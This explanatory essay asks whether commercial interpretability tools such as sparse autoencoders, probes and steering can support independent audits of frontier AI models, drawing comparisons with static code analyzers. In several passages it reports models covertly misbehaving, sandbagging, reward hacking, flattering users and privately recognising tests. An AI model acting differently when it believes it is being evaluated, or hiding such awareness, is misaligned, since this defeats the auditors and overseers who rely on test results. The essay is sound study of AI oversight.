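# Can commercial interpretability tools support credible third-party audits of AI models?

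## Audits, interpretability tools and static analyzers

In a third-party audit of an AI model, an independent outsider examines the model, or its developer's claims about it, and reaches a conclusion that others rely on. Customers, insurers and regulators want such conclusions because they cannot inspect a commercial model themselves. Most outside testing today consists of sending a model questions and reading its answers. Interpretability tools could provide a different kind of evidence. They read or change a model's internal state to explain or predict its behaviour, and a few companies now sell them ready-made. It is still unclear how much a public finding could rely on their output. The closest older technology is the static analyzer, a program that searches source code for errors without running it. Companies have sold static analyzers for more than twenty years, long enough to learn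 when people act on the tools' reports and when they stop reading them.

### What an outsider adds

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for how audits of the leading AI companies should work, gives two reasons why developers' own testing isn't enough, even though it is extensive and developers know their models better than any outsider could. First, a developer cannot foresee every way its system might cause harm outside the company. Second, it has a commercial interest in a reassuring result, and its safety team may be pressured to narrow a test or sign off early to meet a release date. The paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX, where regulators left too much of the certification to the manufacturer, as a warning.

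An auditor may verify claims or evaluate a model or company. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation measures some property of a model or company, whether or not anyone has made a claim about it. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming (covertly working against their developers), favours basing the whole audit on claims. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outsiders verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. An interpretability tool could be used for either purpose, but it is much easier to use one to test a specific claim, such as "This model does not recognise our tests as tests", than to search for anything wrong with the model.

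### Who examines AI models now

Governments, non-profits and private firms all evaluate AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test certain models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety issues that the developers then fixed. METR, the best-known non-profit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in 2025. METR says Anthropic gave it unpublished internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for the review. The defence and technology contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its clients, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026).

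In autumn 2026 the largest developers began to bring outsiders into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and named SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consultancy Accenture as other evaluators. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four "embedded assessors": Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire. The arrangements are modest so far. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Transluce has six weeks, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

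Goodfire is an interpretability company with its own platform. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms from OpenAI under which Goodfire's researchers will use that platform on the internals of OpenAI's models, to monitor and debug training runs and to work on alignment. The primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he seems to be right under the definition above, because an audit produces a conclusion that outsiders rely on, while this engagement exists mainly to help the developer improve its models. The most prominent use of a commercial interpretability tool by an outsider inside a frontier developer, as of late 2026, is therefore closer to consulting than to auditing.

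### What makes an audit credible

AI audits have no settled standard. Krywko found this to be true of audits in general in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, and OpenAI acknowledged it for embedded evaluations in a statement for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Still, a reader with no reason to trust either party would want at least an independent auditor, a stated method, a known error rate, and a result that somebody else can repeat.

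Independence has received the most attention. More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that AI companies not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that payment not depend on the findings. Transluce meets some of these conditions in its pilot by taking no money from OpenAI and keeping editorial control of its report. However, OpenAI can request redactions, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

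Auditors can also have personal ties to the companies they audit. The field is small, and Curi reports complaints that people at METR are too close to the companies they would oversee. METR responds that it accepts no funding from frontier laboratories. Lilian Edwards, a law professor whom Krywko interviewed, expects auditors who share an office with a company's staff to adopt the staff's outlook, and she calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

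With a stated method, readers know what the auditor did, with what access, and what would have counted as failure. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, a scientific practice in which the investigator writes down the questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results. Pre-registration matters more for interpretability tools than for most instruments because a tool may split a model's internal state into thousands of labelled parts, and an auditor who searches them without a plan will probably find something that looks suspicious.

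To make audits repeatable, Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to record their procedures, evidence and reasoning in enough detail that a second auditor with the same access could retrace the work and check the outcome. They also suggest measuring how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. If an audit relies on a commercial tool, the second auditor needs the same version of that tool, so the audit's credibility depends partly on the vendor.

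Error rates get the least discussion. The conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum letter govern people, companies and contracts, and none concerns how often the auditor's tools are wrong. A tool's false-alarm rate is the fraction of sound cases it wrongly flags, and its miss rate is the fraction of real problems it fails to report. Suppose an auditor announces that a tool found signs of deception in a model. The announcement means little if the tool finds such signs in half of all honest models, but it is alarming if the tool does so in only one in ten thousand. Neither the auditor nor the reader can interpret the result without knowing the false-alarm rate.

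### Looking inside a model

An auditor's level of access determines what a tool can examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes these levels with terms borrowed from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to the system and study the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) and activations (the numbers the model computes while processing a text), and may also train the model further. Grey-box access covers everything in between, such as a view of some activations and nothing else. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, training data, source code and the developer's own test results.

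Suppose an auditor pastes a weak business plan into a chat window and asks what the model thinks of it, and the model replies that the plan is brilliant. A black-box auditor sees that reply and can rephrase the question. A white-box auditor can also see the many thousands of numbers the model computed to produce the reply.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because querying yields concrete evidence about the actual system under audit and works whatever the system's design. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful but compare a purely black-box audit to judging software without reading its source code. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying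 flaw.

A model's answers may also mislead auditors because they can depend on who is asking. In August 2026 Transluce varied the identity that a user presented to several leading models while keeping the tasks the same. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer employees of AI laboratories more cautiously. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models. If neither the answer nor the written reasoning shows what a model has inferred about its examiner, the activations are an obvious next place to look.

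Raw activations are long lists of unlabeled numbers, and interpretability tools are meant to label them. In the business plan example, a tool might isolate a feature, meaning a recurring pattern in the activations, that fires strongly when the model reads or writes flattery and weakly otherwise. Sparse autoencoders are one common way to find such features. If the feature fires strongly while the model praises the plan, the auditor has some evidence that the model was flattering the user and had not simply misjudged the plan. The reply alone could not settle this. But a person or another AI system chose the label "flattery" after looking at texts on which the feature fired, and the feature might fire just as strongly on texts that aren't flattery, such as birthday cards.

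### Why static analyzers are the comparison

Static analyzers also give their users evidence from inside a complex artefact, and their example problem is simpler. When several parts of a program share data, each part acquires a lock before it touches the data and releases the lock afterwards, so that no two of them interfere. Here is a withdrawal from a bank account, in simplified code:

```
lock(account);
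if (balance < amount)
    return ERROR;
balance = balance - amount;
unlock(account);
```

The function works when the customer has enough money. Otherwise, it returns before the last line and leaves the account locked, so the next part of the program that needs the account waits forever. A tester who tries only successful withdrawals will never see the fault. A static analyzer can find it without running the program. It follows each path through the code, finds one on which a lock has no matching unlock, and reports it. Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010) use the rule about locks in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* to explain how their own analyzer worked.

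A static analyzer produces a list of suspected faults, and a person must then decide which are real. Users of interpretability tools have to judge their tools' findings in the same way. The two technologies also have similar aims. Bessey and colleagues tried to find as many errors as possible, not to prove that a program had none, and they skipped code that their tool handled badly.

The history of static analyzers may be the most useful part of the comparison. Bessey and colleagues, who were academics, took a research tool to market in 2002, expecting it to need little more than "a pretty box" around the technology. In the laboratory, they write, the tool's users were the people who had built it. Customers often understood little about it, had little interest in helping to develop it, and typically called any error message that confused them false, though others were eager to learn how it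 worked. Interpretability tools are now starting to make the same move, from the researchers who built them to auditors who had no part in building them.

Most of the evidence on how static analyzers made that transition comes from three companies. Bessey and colleagues founded Coverity on their research and have described its first years of selling to outside customers. Google's engineers have reported which warnings programmers across the company fixed and which they ignored. Facebook's engineers have described analyzers that comment on a programmer's change while colleagues are still reviewing it.

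### Where the comparison is weak

Bessey and colleagues attribute the success of static analysis to the fact that programming rules "often map clearly to source code". For example, everyone agrees that a program must release a lock it has acquired, and anyone who doubts a reported violation can trace the path through the code. Nobody has written an equivalent rule for activations. A strongly active flattery feature is not a fault by itself, since the model may be summarising a fawning letter or writing dialogue for a courtier. A programmer has to decide whether the code does what the report describes, but an auditor has to decide whether the feature means what its label suggests and then whether its activity in this setting is a fault. Where people struggled to trust reports from static analyzers, they will therefore probably struggle more with reports from interpretability tools.

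The tools' reports also have different readers, so the comparison may be too harsh on interpretability tools. Many programmers with deadlines ignore warnings, whereas an auditor's job is to examine them. Six people with four months can investigate many false leads, so a tool that programmers would have abandoned in a week might still be useful in an audit.

False warnings do more harm in an audit, however. A programmer who believes one loses an hour, while an auditor who publishes one has publicly accused a company, which will contest it. The auditor also has a harder time checking, because programmers usually know the code that a warning concerns or can ask the colleague who wrote it. An outside auditor did not build the model and may have to ask the auditee's staff what a strange reading means. According to the terms that Mowshowitz reproduces, Apollo Research can publish what it learns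 from such conversations in its pilot at OpenAI only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently.

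## What the products on sale do

In late 2026 an outside auditor can subscribe to a commercial interpretability tool for $1,000 a month and download others for free. All of these tools work from a model's weights and activations, so the auditor, or someone acting for the auditor, has to be able to load the model. A subscription doesn't give access to closed models. Goodfire, which now works inside OpenAI, sells the best-known of these products and has already replaced its product once.

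### Ember and its withdrawal

Goodfire launched Ember on 23 December 2024. It hosted two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, on Goodfire's computers and gave customers access to them over the internet through an API. Goodfire had already broken the models' activations into labelled features. According to Goodfire's *Quickstart*, a customer could search for features relevant to a task, see which ones were active in a set of texts, turn them up or down, and save the altered model.

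Ember was probably the easiest of Goodfire's products for an outside evaluator to use. Apollo Research was an early customer. Socket lists a small package, *ember-inspect*, that ran Ember's models inside Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Goodfire advertised Ember for alignment research and for making models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model past its safeguards. Early partners also used it to raise scores on safety benchmarks and to study how a model handles personal data. These uses did not include auditing someone else's model, and Ember could hardly have been used for that, since at launch it supported only two models, both of which anyone could download.

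Ember's public interface lasted about fourteen months. Goodfire has deprecated both the demo and the API, according to a February 2026 notice at the top of its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. The Inspect package needed a Goodfire key to run, so it could work only as long as the service did.

### Silico

Silico, which Goodfire launched in April 2026, lets users study a model's features through an AI agent. The user sets a research goal. According to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*, the agent plans experiments, runs them across many computers, monitors them and returns results that the user can inspect. It can use probes, sparse autoencoders, causal analysis and data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to examples in its training data.

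Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, said on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Thinking in Silico* that the $1,000 a month buys credits for five to ten autonomous experiments a week. Users can also spend the credits on computing time, but those who use their own computers pay nothing for it. Goodfire halves the price for the first two months and offers grants to researchers in AI safety and the life sciences. It is unclear whether the price is for individuals or for each seat at a company. The show's notes describe an individual subscription, while its host, in The Cognitive Revolution newsletter, gives the figure as a price per seat for enterprises. Either way, the sum is small. Six seats for four months, enough for a team the size of Apollo Research's at OpenAI, would cost $24,000 at the full rate, while a project staffed by Goodfire's own researchers can reach seven figures.

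According to the research firm Verdantix, individual researchers can download Silico for macOS, and companies can install an enterprise version on their own infrastructure. An auditor would usually need the enterprise version, because few developers will let their weights leave their own systems. Balsam says that Silico can handle models of more than a trillion parameters. He also says that the platform offers only OpenAI and Anthropic models. He almost certainly means the models that drive the agent, not the models a subscriber can inspect, because neither company releases the weights of its leading models.

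Goodfire's product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, is aimed at companies that are training or fine-tuning a model. The page advertises five uses: seeing what drives a prediction, checking the health of a model's internal representations, debugging failures, improving behaviour, and getting more out of less data. An auditor might want the first three. But the page has nothing about examining a model on someone else's behalf, and Goodfire has no reason to build what only an auditor needs, such as a frozen version of the tool or a published false-alarm rate for each feature.

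Some of Goodfire's restrictions to prevent misuse would also hinder auditors. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that nobody should run long cybersecurity projects on Silico without talking to Goodfire first, and that he would not want users to strip the safeguards from very large, capable models. These rules are sensible for a product that gives AI agents access to computing clusters, but an auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could become may have to do exactly what they restrict, and would need the vendor's permission as well as the developer's.

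### Free alternatives

Much of what Ember offered is available free elsewhere. Neuronpedia is a website with open-source code where anyone can look up features from published sparse autoencoders, read the texts that activate each feature most, and turn up some of the features. Google DeepMind has published Gemma Scope, a large collection of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma models. Programming libraries such as TransformerLens and NNsight let users record and change the activations of open-weight models. Goodfire released the weights of Ember's two autoencoders in January 2025 (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*), so anyone who downloaded them can keep using them without Ember.

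A sparse autoencoder works only on the model, and usually only the layer, it was trained on. The published ones cover popular open models. An auditor facing a new or private model has to train another, which takes computing power, a large sample of the model's activations, and some skill. Silico's subscribers are mostly paying for help with this work.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

At each layer, a language model has one activation, x, for each token (a word or part of a word). In Llama 3.3 70B it is a list of 8,192 numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few named ingredients:

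```
f    = ReLU(W x + b)
x̂    = b' + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + ...
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + ...)
```

The first line computes how strongly each feature is present. W has one row per feature, b shifts each result up or down, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so most features have zero strength. In the second line, each feature i has a direction dᵢ, which is a list of numbers as long as x. The SAE multiplies each direction by its feature's strength and adds the results to a fixed baseline b' to get x̂, its reconstruction of the original activation. Training adjusts W, b, b' and the directions to reduce the loss, which is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty, weighted by λ, on the total strength of the features.

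The penalty can lead an SAE to use fewer features and accept a small reconstruction error. Suppose an activation has only two entries, x = (1.2, 1.6), and there are three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let λ be 0.1 and the baseline zero. The SAE could reconstruct x exactly from the first two features, with strengths 1.2 and 1.6, at a loss of 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28. It could also use the third feature alone at strength 1.95, which gives x̂ = (1.17, 1.56). The loss is then 0.0025 from the error plus 0.195 from the penalty, or 0.1975. Using the third feature at strength 2 would reconstruct x exactly, but the loss would be slightly higher, at 0.2. Training therefore favors the single feature at strength 1.95.

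(There is a loophole. Training could make a direction longer and its feature strength smaller, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Designers close it by fixing the length of each direction or by multiplying each strength by that length.)

A real SAE has tens of thousands of features. Goodfire's SAEs read layer 50 of the larger Llama model, where about 121 features are active at a time, and layer 19 of the smaller one, where about 91 are. Training doesn't name the features, so afterwards a language model reads the texts on which each feature fired most strongly and writes a short label for what they have in common.

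Goodfire writes that its SAEs capture only a fraction of the model's computation, partly because it trained them on a limited set of internet chats and partly because SAEs in general do not reconstruct activations completely. Early evidence suggests that making them bigger would not by itself fix this. Before offering the features to the public, Goodfire also removed about 30% of them for the smaller model and 3.5% for the larger. Some of these were dead features, which never fire, and others were harmful features, mostly related to graphic descriptions of crime. An auditor looking for harmful tendencies would need those most, though safety researchers could ask Goodfire for the full set.

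### Probes and steering

An auditor who already knows what to look for may not need an SAE at all. A probe computes one number from the activation:

```
score = σ(w · x + c)
```

Here w is a list of weights as long as x, c is a constant, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. To build a deception probe, a researcher collects activations from honest and deceptive texts and adjusts w and c until deceptive texts score near 1 and honest ones near 0. The researcher also chooses a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. Probes need little enough computing power to run on everything a model does, and Balsam says that nearly every leading laboratory, with the possible exception of OpenAI, now uses them as safeguards. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by cheating at the task.

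A probe can rely on any difference between the two sets of examples used to train it. If all the deceptive texts come from role-play and the honest ones from encyclopaedias, the researcher may have built a role-play detector, which will score well on similar texts but wrongly flag a play as deceptive.

SAEs and probes show that some information is present in the activations, but the model may not be using it. Steering tests whether it is. The researcher adds a direction to the activation while the model is running and watches the output:

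```
x_new = x + α d
```

A positive α strengthens the concept. Setting α to minus the feature's current strength removes the feature. If removing a flattery feature makes the model criticise a bad business plan, the feature was influencing the model's response.

Steering can also damage the model, which Goodfire measured by steering Llama 3.3 70B with a pirate feature. It asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy at increasing values of α, and Claude scored the answers for coherence and pirate style. Traces of pirate speech first appeared at 0.4, and the style shifted fully at around 0.5. At 0.6 most of the facts were still right, but the size of the galaxy was wrong. At 1 many facts were wrong, and speeds were given in knots. By 1.4 every factual claim was false, yet Claude still gave the answer a high score. An auditor who sees a steered model misbehave therefore has to judge whether steering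 exposed a tendency or damaged the model, and can't leave that to an automatic grader that checks only coherence and style.

Balsam now explains this narrow usable range by saying that models do not store every concept as a separate straight direction. They seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, so steering in a straight line from Monday to Friday passes near the centre, where there are no days. The model has never had to process activations there, so it produces nonsense. Goodfire has been developing replacements for SAEs in which each feature is a small group of directions instead of one, and it reports that steering along the curve works much better than cutting across it.

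Goodfire found that narrower, sparser SAEs from the middle of a model were better for steering, while broader ones from early or late layers were likely to be better for classification. An auditor might therefore need one SAE to find a suspicious feature and another to test it, and the same feature might not exist in both.

### Tools that describe activations in words

Some newer tools produce sentences instead of a list of features. An activation oracle, for example, is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input, along with ordinary text, and answer questions about them. An auditor could give it the activation from the word "brilliant" and ask whether the audited model believes the plan is good.

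*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that explains activations without needing questions about them. It uses two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a written description, and the reconstructor predicts the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the prediction is close to the original, so the description has to contain the information needed to reconstruct the activation. The design is the same as an SAE's, with a paragraph of English in place of the list of feature strengths.

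Anthropic used these autoencoders in its own audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In some cases the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested when it had not said so in its output, which an outside auditor would want to know. The researchers published their training code and trained versions for popular open models. They also checked their case studies with other methods, which was warranted because training rewards a description only for being useful to the reconstructor, not for being true or even readable. The two networks could in principle settle on a code in which a false phrase reliably stands for some pattern of numbers. The descriptions did become more informative during training across three Claude models. But readers are more likely to trust a fluent false sentence than a badly labelled feature, because they don't see the texts behind the sentence.

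### From a prompt to a hypothesis

Suppose the model in the earlier example of the weak business plan is Llama 3.3 70B and the tool is Goodfire's published SAE. (The readings are invented.) The auditor pastes in the plan, and the model calls it brilliant. The auditor records the model's layer 50 activations as it writes the reply, then runs them through the SAE. On the word "brilliant", 118 features are active. One of the strongest, with an activation of 6.2, is labeled "flattery and excessive praise". The auditor can now hypothesize that the model could tell the plan was weak and praised it to please the user.

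The first error may have occurred in the reconstruction. The 118 features add up to approximately the original activation, and the SAE discards the remainder. If the information about how the model really evaluates the plan is in that remainder, or in a layer other than 50, the auditor won't see it. This kind of error mostly hides information. An auditor can measure its size by replacing x with x̂ and checking how much worse the model gets at predicting text, but that doesn't show what is missing.

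The feature's label may also be misleading. The texts behind it may all be fulsome letters to kings, while at a strength of 6.2 the feature responds to any warm language, including deserved praise. The auditor can check the label by running the same test on an excellent plan. If the feature reads 6.2 there too, it tracks praise whether or not the praise is sincere. The feature can also miss flattery. Researchers have found that a specific feature can activate in place of a more general one, which they call absorption. If the SAE happens to have a separate feature for praising start-up companies, the flattery feature may not activate on this plan even when the model is flattering the user. Goodfire raised absorption as an open question about some of its own features.

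Even if the label survives, the reading doesn't establish the motive in the hypothesis. The feature might represent the *user's* hope for flattery, and the praise might still match the model's actual assessment of the plan. To test whether the feature contributed to the verdict, the auditor can remove it and ask again. If the model now lists the plan's weaknesses, while removing other features of similar strength changes nothing, the feature probably helped to produce the praise. That result would apply only to this plan, so the auditor would have to repeat the test over many plans and many kinds of request before concluding that the model flatters its users.

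### Reading neurons directly

In autumn 2026 some of Goodfire's own researchers began to argue that the SAE is unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata points out that an SAE is a second model, which researchers study in place of the first. Researchers adopted SAEs because individual neurons, the units a network is built from, seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an early image model, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks researchers misread it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the essay, he traces the neuron's behaviour to a V shape that cats and cars share. He attributes much of the remaining difficulty to that model's architecture, and finds that with later architectural improvements at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret.

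Not everyone accepts this. Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Cammarata himself calls the idea a working hypothesis. But two more detailed studies followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely, and they published an atlas of them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that steering a model through its neurons works about as well as using trained tools, though neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

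Neurons appeal to auditors because their activations can be read directly from the model. This avoids reconstruction error and the need to train, license or store a second network, so an auditor with the weights could start work on a new model at once. Someone still has to label the neurons. Tigges and colleagues test their labels by checking, among other things, whether a description can be used to predict how strongly the neuron will fire. This is a stricter standard than whether the description plausibly summarizes the few texts that activate the neuron most.

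Balsam gives an example of such work. Transluce has collected questions to which language models reliably give strange answers. In one, a person at a party has had four drinks while everyone else has had eight, and asks whether to drive home. Models tend to answer yes. A Goodfire researcher traced the mistake to a single neuron that responded too weakly to the number of drinks. Turning it up corrected the answer, without side effects by Balsam's account. This work includes the causal test that the flattery example needed. But Transluce had already found the bad answer by asking the question, and the researcher used the model's internals to explain it.

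## What access the tools need

Bessey and colleagues call "No Check = No Bug" the fundamental law of bug finding, meaning that a tool finds nothing in code it hasn't checked. Two corollaries got in the way of sales. A tool cannot check code it doesn't see or code it can't parse. Interpretability tools face both limits, and many also need a component trained on the model under audit.

### How a working tool failed at customers' sites

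To see all of a customer's code, Coverity's engineers had to follow the customer's build system, the scripts that turn source files into a running program. Their first method recorded the commands from *make*, a common build program, then ran them again with Coverity's checker in place of the compiler. One prospective customer had never heard of *make*, and Coverity gave up on the sale. At another company, the script misread a directory name, and the customer's own clean-up command then deleted every file on the machine. The engineers later learned to intercept everything the build did, so the user only had to type one extra word before the build command. But the build engineer at one large company started the build by pushing a button, so he had no command to add the word to.

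Customers also refused to let Coverity change anything on their systems. Many set up a separate test machine instead, where the build often didn't work in the first place.

Parsing was harder, because programmers write whatever their compiler accepts. At a large networking company, a file that many others relied on gave two inputs of one function the same name. The company's compiler accepted this. Coverity's tool correctly rejected the file, along with every file that used it, and the customer blamed the tool. Coverity ended up writing translation code for each compiler, and a full-time team worked only on this without ever finishing. The code for 18 common compilers ranged from 160 to 1,848 lines each. Coverity also bought discontinued compilers on eBay.

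Coverity's engineers could rarely look at the code that had caused their tool trouble, because customers almost always refused to share source code, even under a nondisclosure agreement. The engineers had to retype the problem from memory or listen to someone recite it over the phone. The tool could find serious errors in almost any large program, but only where it had access to the code.

### What each method needs

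Interpretability tools can't work through a chat window or an ordinary API, which returns only text. Even having the weights may not be enough. The software that serves a large model merges steps to run faster, which can keep some intermediate numbers from being stored in memory, where the tools could read them. The auditor may have to run the model in slower software and then confirm that it still behaves like the deployed version.

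The tool also needs information about which part of the model each number belongs to. TransformerLens, for example, uses common names for the parts of different models, so somebody has to write conversion code for each new model family, much as Coverity did for each compiler. A closed model may have an architecture that nobody outside the company has seen.

Coverity's tool could apply the same rule about locks to any program it could parse, but SAEs and probes don't carry over from one model to another.

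| Method | Access to the model | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations at one or a few layers | Labelled examples and modest computing power |
| Existing SAE | Activations at the layer it was trained on | The SAE and its feature labels |
| New SAE | Activations at that layer for a very large sample of text | Storage, computing power and time to label features |
| Steering | Permission to change activations during a run | A direction from a probe, an SAE or paired examples |
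| Natural language autoencoder | Weights, because both networks are copies of the model | Enough computing power to train two large models |
| Comparison across training | Activations or weights from two versions | An earlier checkpoint, meaning a copy saved during training |
| Data attribution | Usually gradients, which show how changing each weight would change the output | The training data |

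Activations take up far more space than the text they come from. One Llama 3.3 70B activation has 8,192 numbers, which take up about 16 kilobytes at two bytes each, while the text of the token takes up about four bytes. An auditor who trained an SAE on a billion tokens would need about 16 terabytes to store the activations from a single layer. Training the SAE on the developer's own computers would usually be more practical than sending that much data out.

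Earlier checkpoints and training data help auditors trace the causes of a model's behavior. Suppose a probe finds signs of flattery in a model's reply to a weak business plan, but only after the last stage of training. The auditor then knows to look at the data from that stage, if the developer will share it.

### What outside evaluators receive

Outside evaluators have rarely had any of this access. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most had the same access as ordinary users. A few got early or privileged access, nearly always through an API, and evaluators rarely if ever saw model internals or training data. Some companies also switched to a compressed version of the model when their servers were busy, without telling the evaluator. This would be a particular problem for interpretability tools, because compression alters activations, so an alarm threshold set on the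 full model may be wrong for the compressed one.

Evaluators are short of time as well. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An auditor who had to train, label and test an SAE could easily use up the week before examining the model. The developer could save time by supplying its own SAE, but the auditor would then be relying on a tool built by the company being audited.

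The pilots at OpenAI in autumn 2026 are longer, and Goodfire's pilot includes work on model internals. They are still a small exception to the pattern Brundage and colleagues describe.

Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state how much confidence it can support. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each with its own access:

- **AAL-1, limited assurance.** The auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system. Access is through an API to several versions of the model, with its written reasoning and its scores for each possible next token. The auditor also sees some internal documents but takes much of what the company says on trust.
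- **AAL-2, moderate assurance.** Over several months, the auditor gets grey-box access to key systems, reads internal safety documents, interviews staff and repeats some of the company's own tests.
- **AAL-3, high assurance.** The engagement lasts years. Auditors have white-box access to all the company's models, see the training data and may examine any process or decision.
- **AAL-4, very high assurance.** Several independent teams monitor the company continuously, inspect its hardware and use tamper-evident logs. The aim is to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive them.

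They estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

At AAL-1, auditors don't have the access to a model's internals that an interpretability tool needs. At AAL-2, they could use one to investigate sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test), but comprehensive interpretability research is included only at AAL-3. The audits in which a $1,000-a-month tool becomes useful cost about a million dollars.

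An auditor with "grey-box access" can't be sure that a tool will run. Charnock and colleagues include some activations in grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues list interpretability among the methods that need something very close to white-box access. An auditor who plans to use a particular tool would do better to have the contract specify the layers, the number of tokens and the right to change activations.

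### Why auditors want internals and developers withhold them

Casper and colleagues illustrate the value of white-box access with an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect examples of the model not pandering, which can't rule pandering out. But if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This is right in principle, but I expect very few models would pass this test.

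A capable model given the text "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly encode that information, but the auditor still has to find out whether it affects the model's answers.

A stronger argument for deeper access is that models can recognise tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 in which the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers deleted the model's written reasoning about being tested. The experiment required permission to edit the model's reasoning, but not access to its activations. Auditors need activations when a model recognises a test without writing that down. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview with probes and a tool that puts activations into words, and found unstated awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. Those tools make errors,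 so the true rate is uncertain, but an auditor reading only the model's text would have missed most of these cases.

Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators should get whatever access a developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators don't need it. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from this rule, but the rule is modest because developers would only have to share access they have already built for themselves.

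Developers mainly fear that their models will be stolen. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a project supported by Google, uses this case in rating the risks of each kind of access. It rates the risk of model theft as high when outsiders can read a model's internals. Permission to change the internals carries the most risk overall, because an intruder could remove safeguards or plant a hidden behaviour. Steering a model therefore raises more security concerns than reading a probe.

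Their rating for reading puts weights and activations in one category. This probably overstates the danger of showing an auditor a few activations, which would not give away the whole model as the weights would. Activations do leak some information, however. Casper and colleagues warn that some combinations of weights and activations could let an outsider reconstruct parts of the model, and researchers have worked out a model's internal dimensions from its output probabilities alone.

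Trade secrets can also leak through people. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly hire each other's staff. A more ordinary objection is the extra work for staff, who have to set up secure access, answer questions and supervise visitors, sometimes just before a release.

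### What the law provides

The broadest legal power is in *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and may request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

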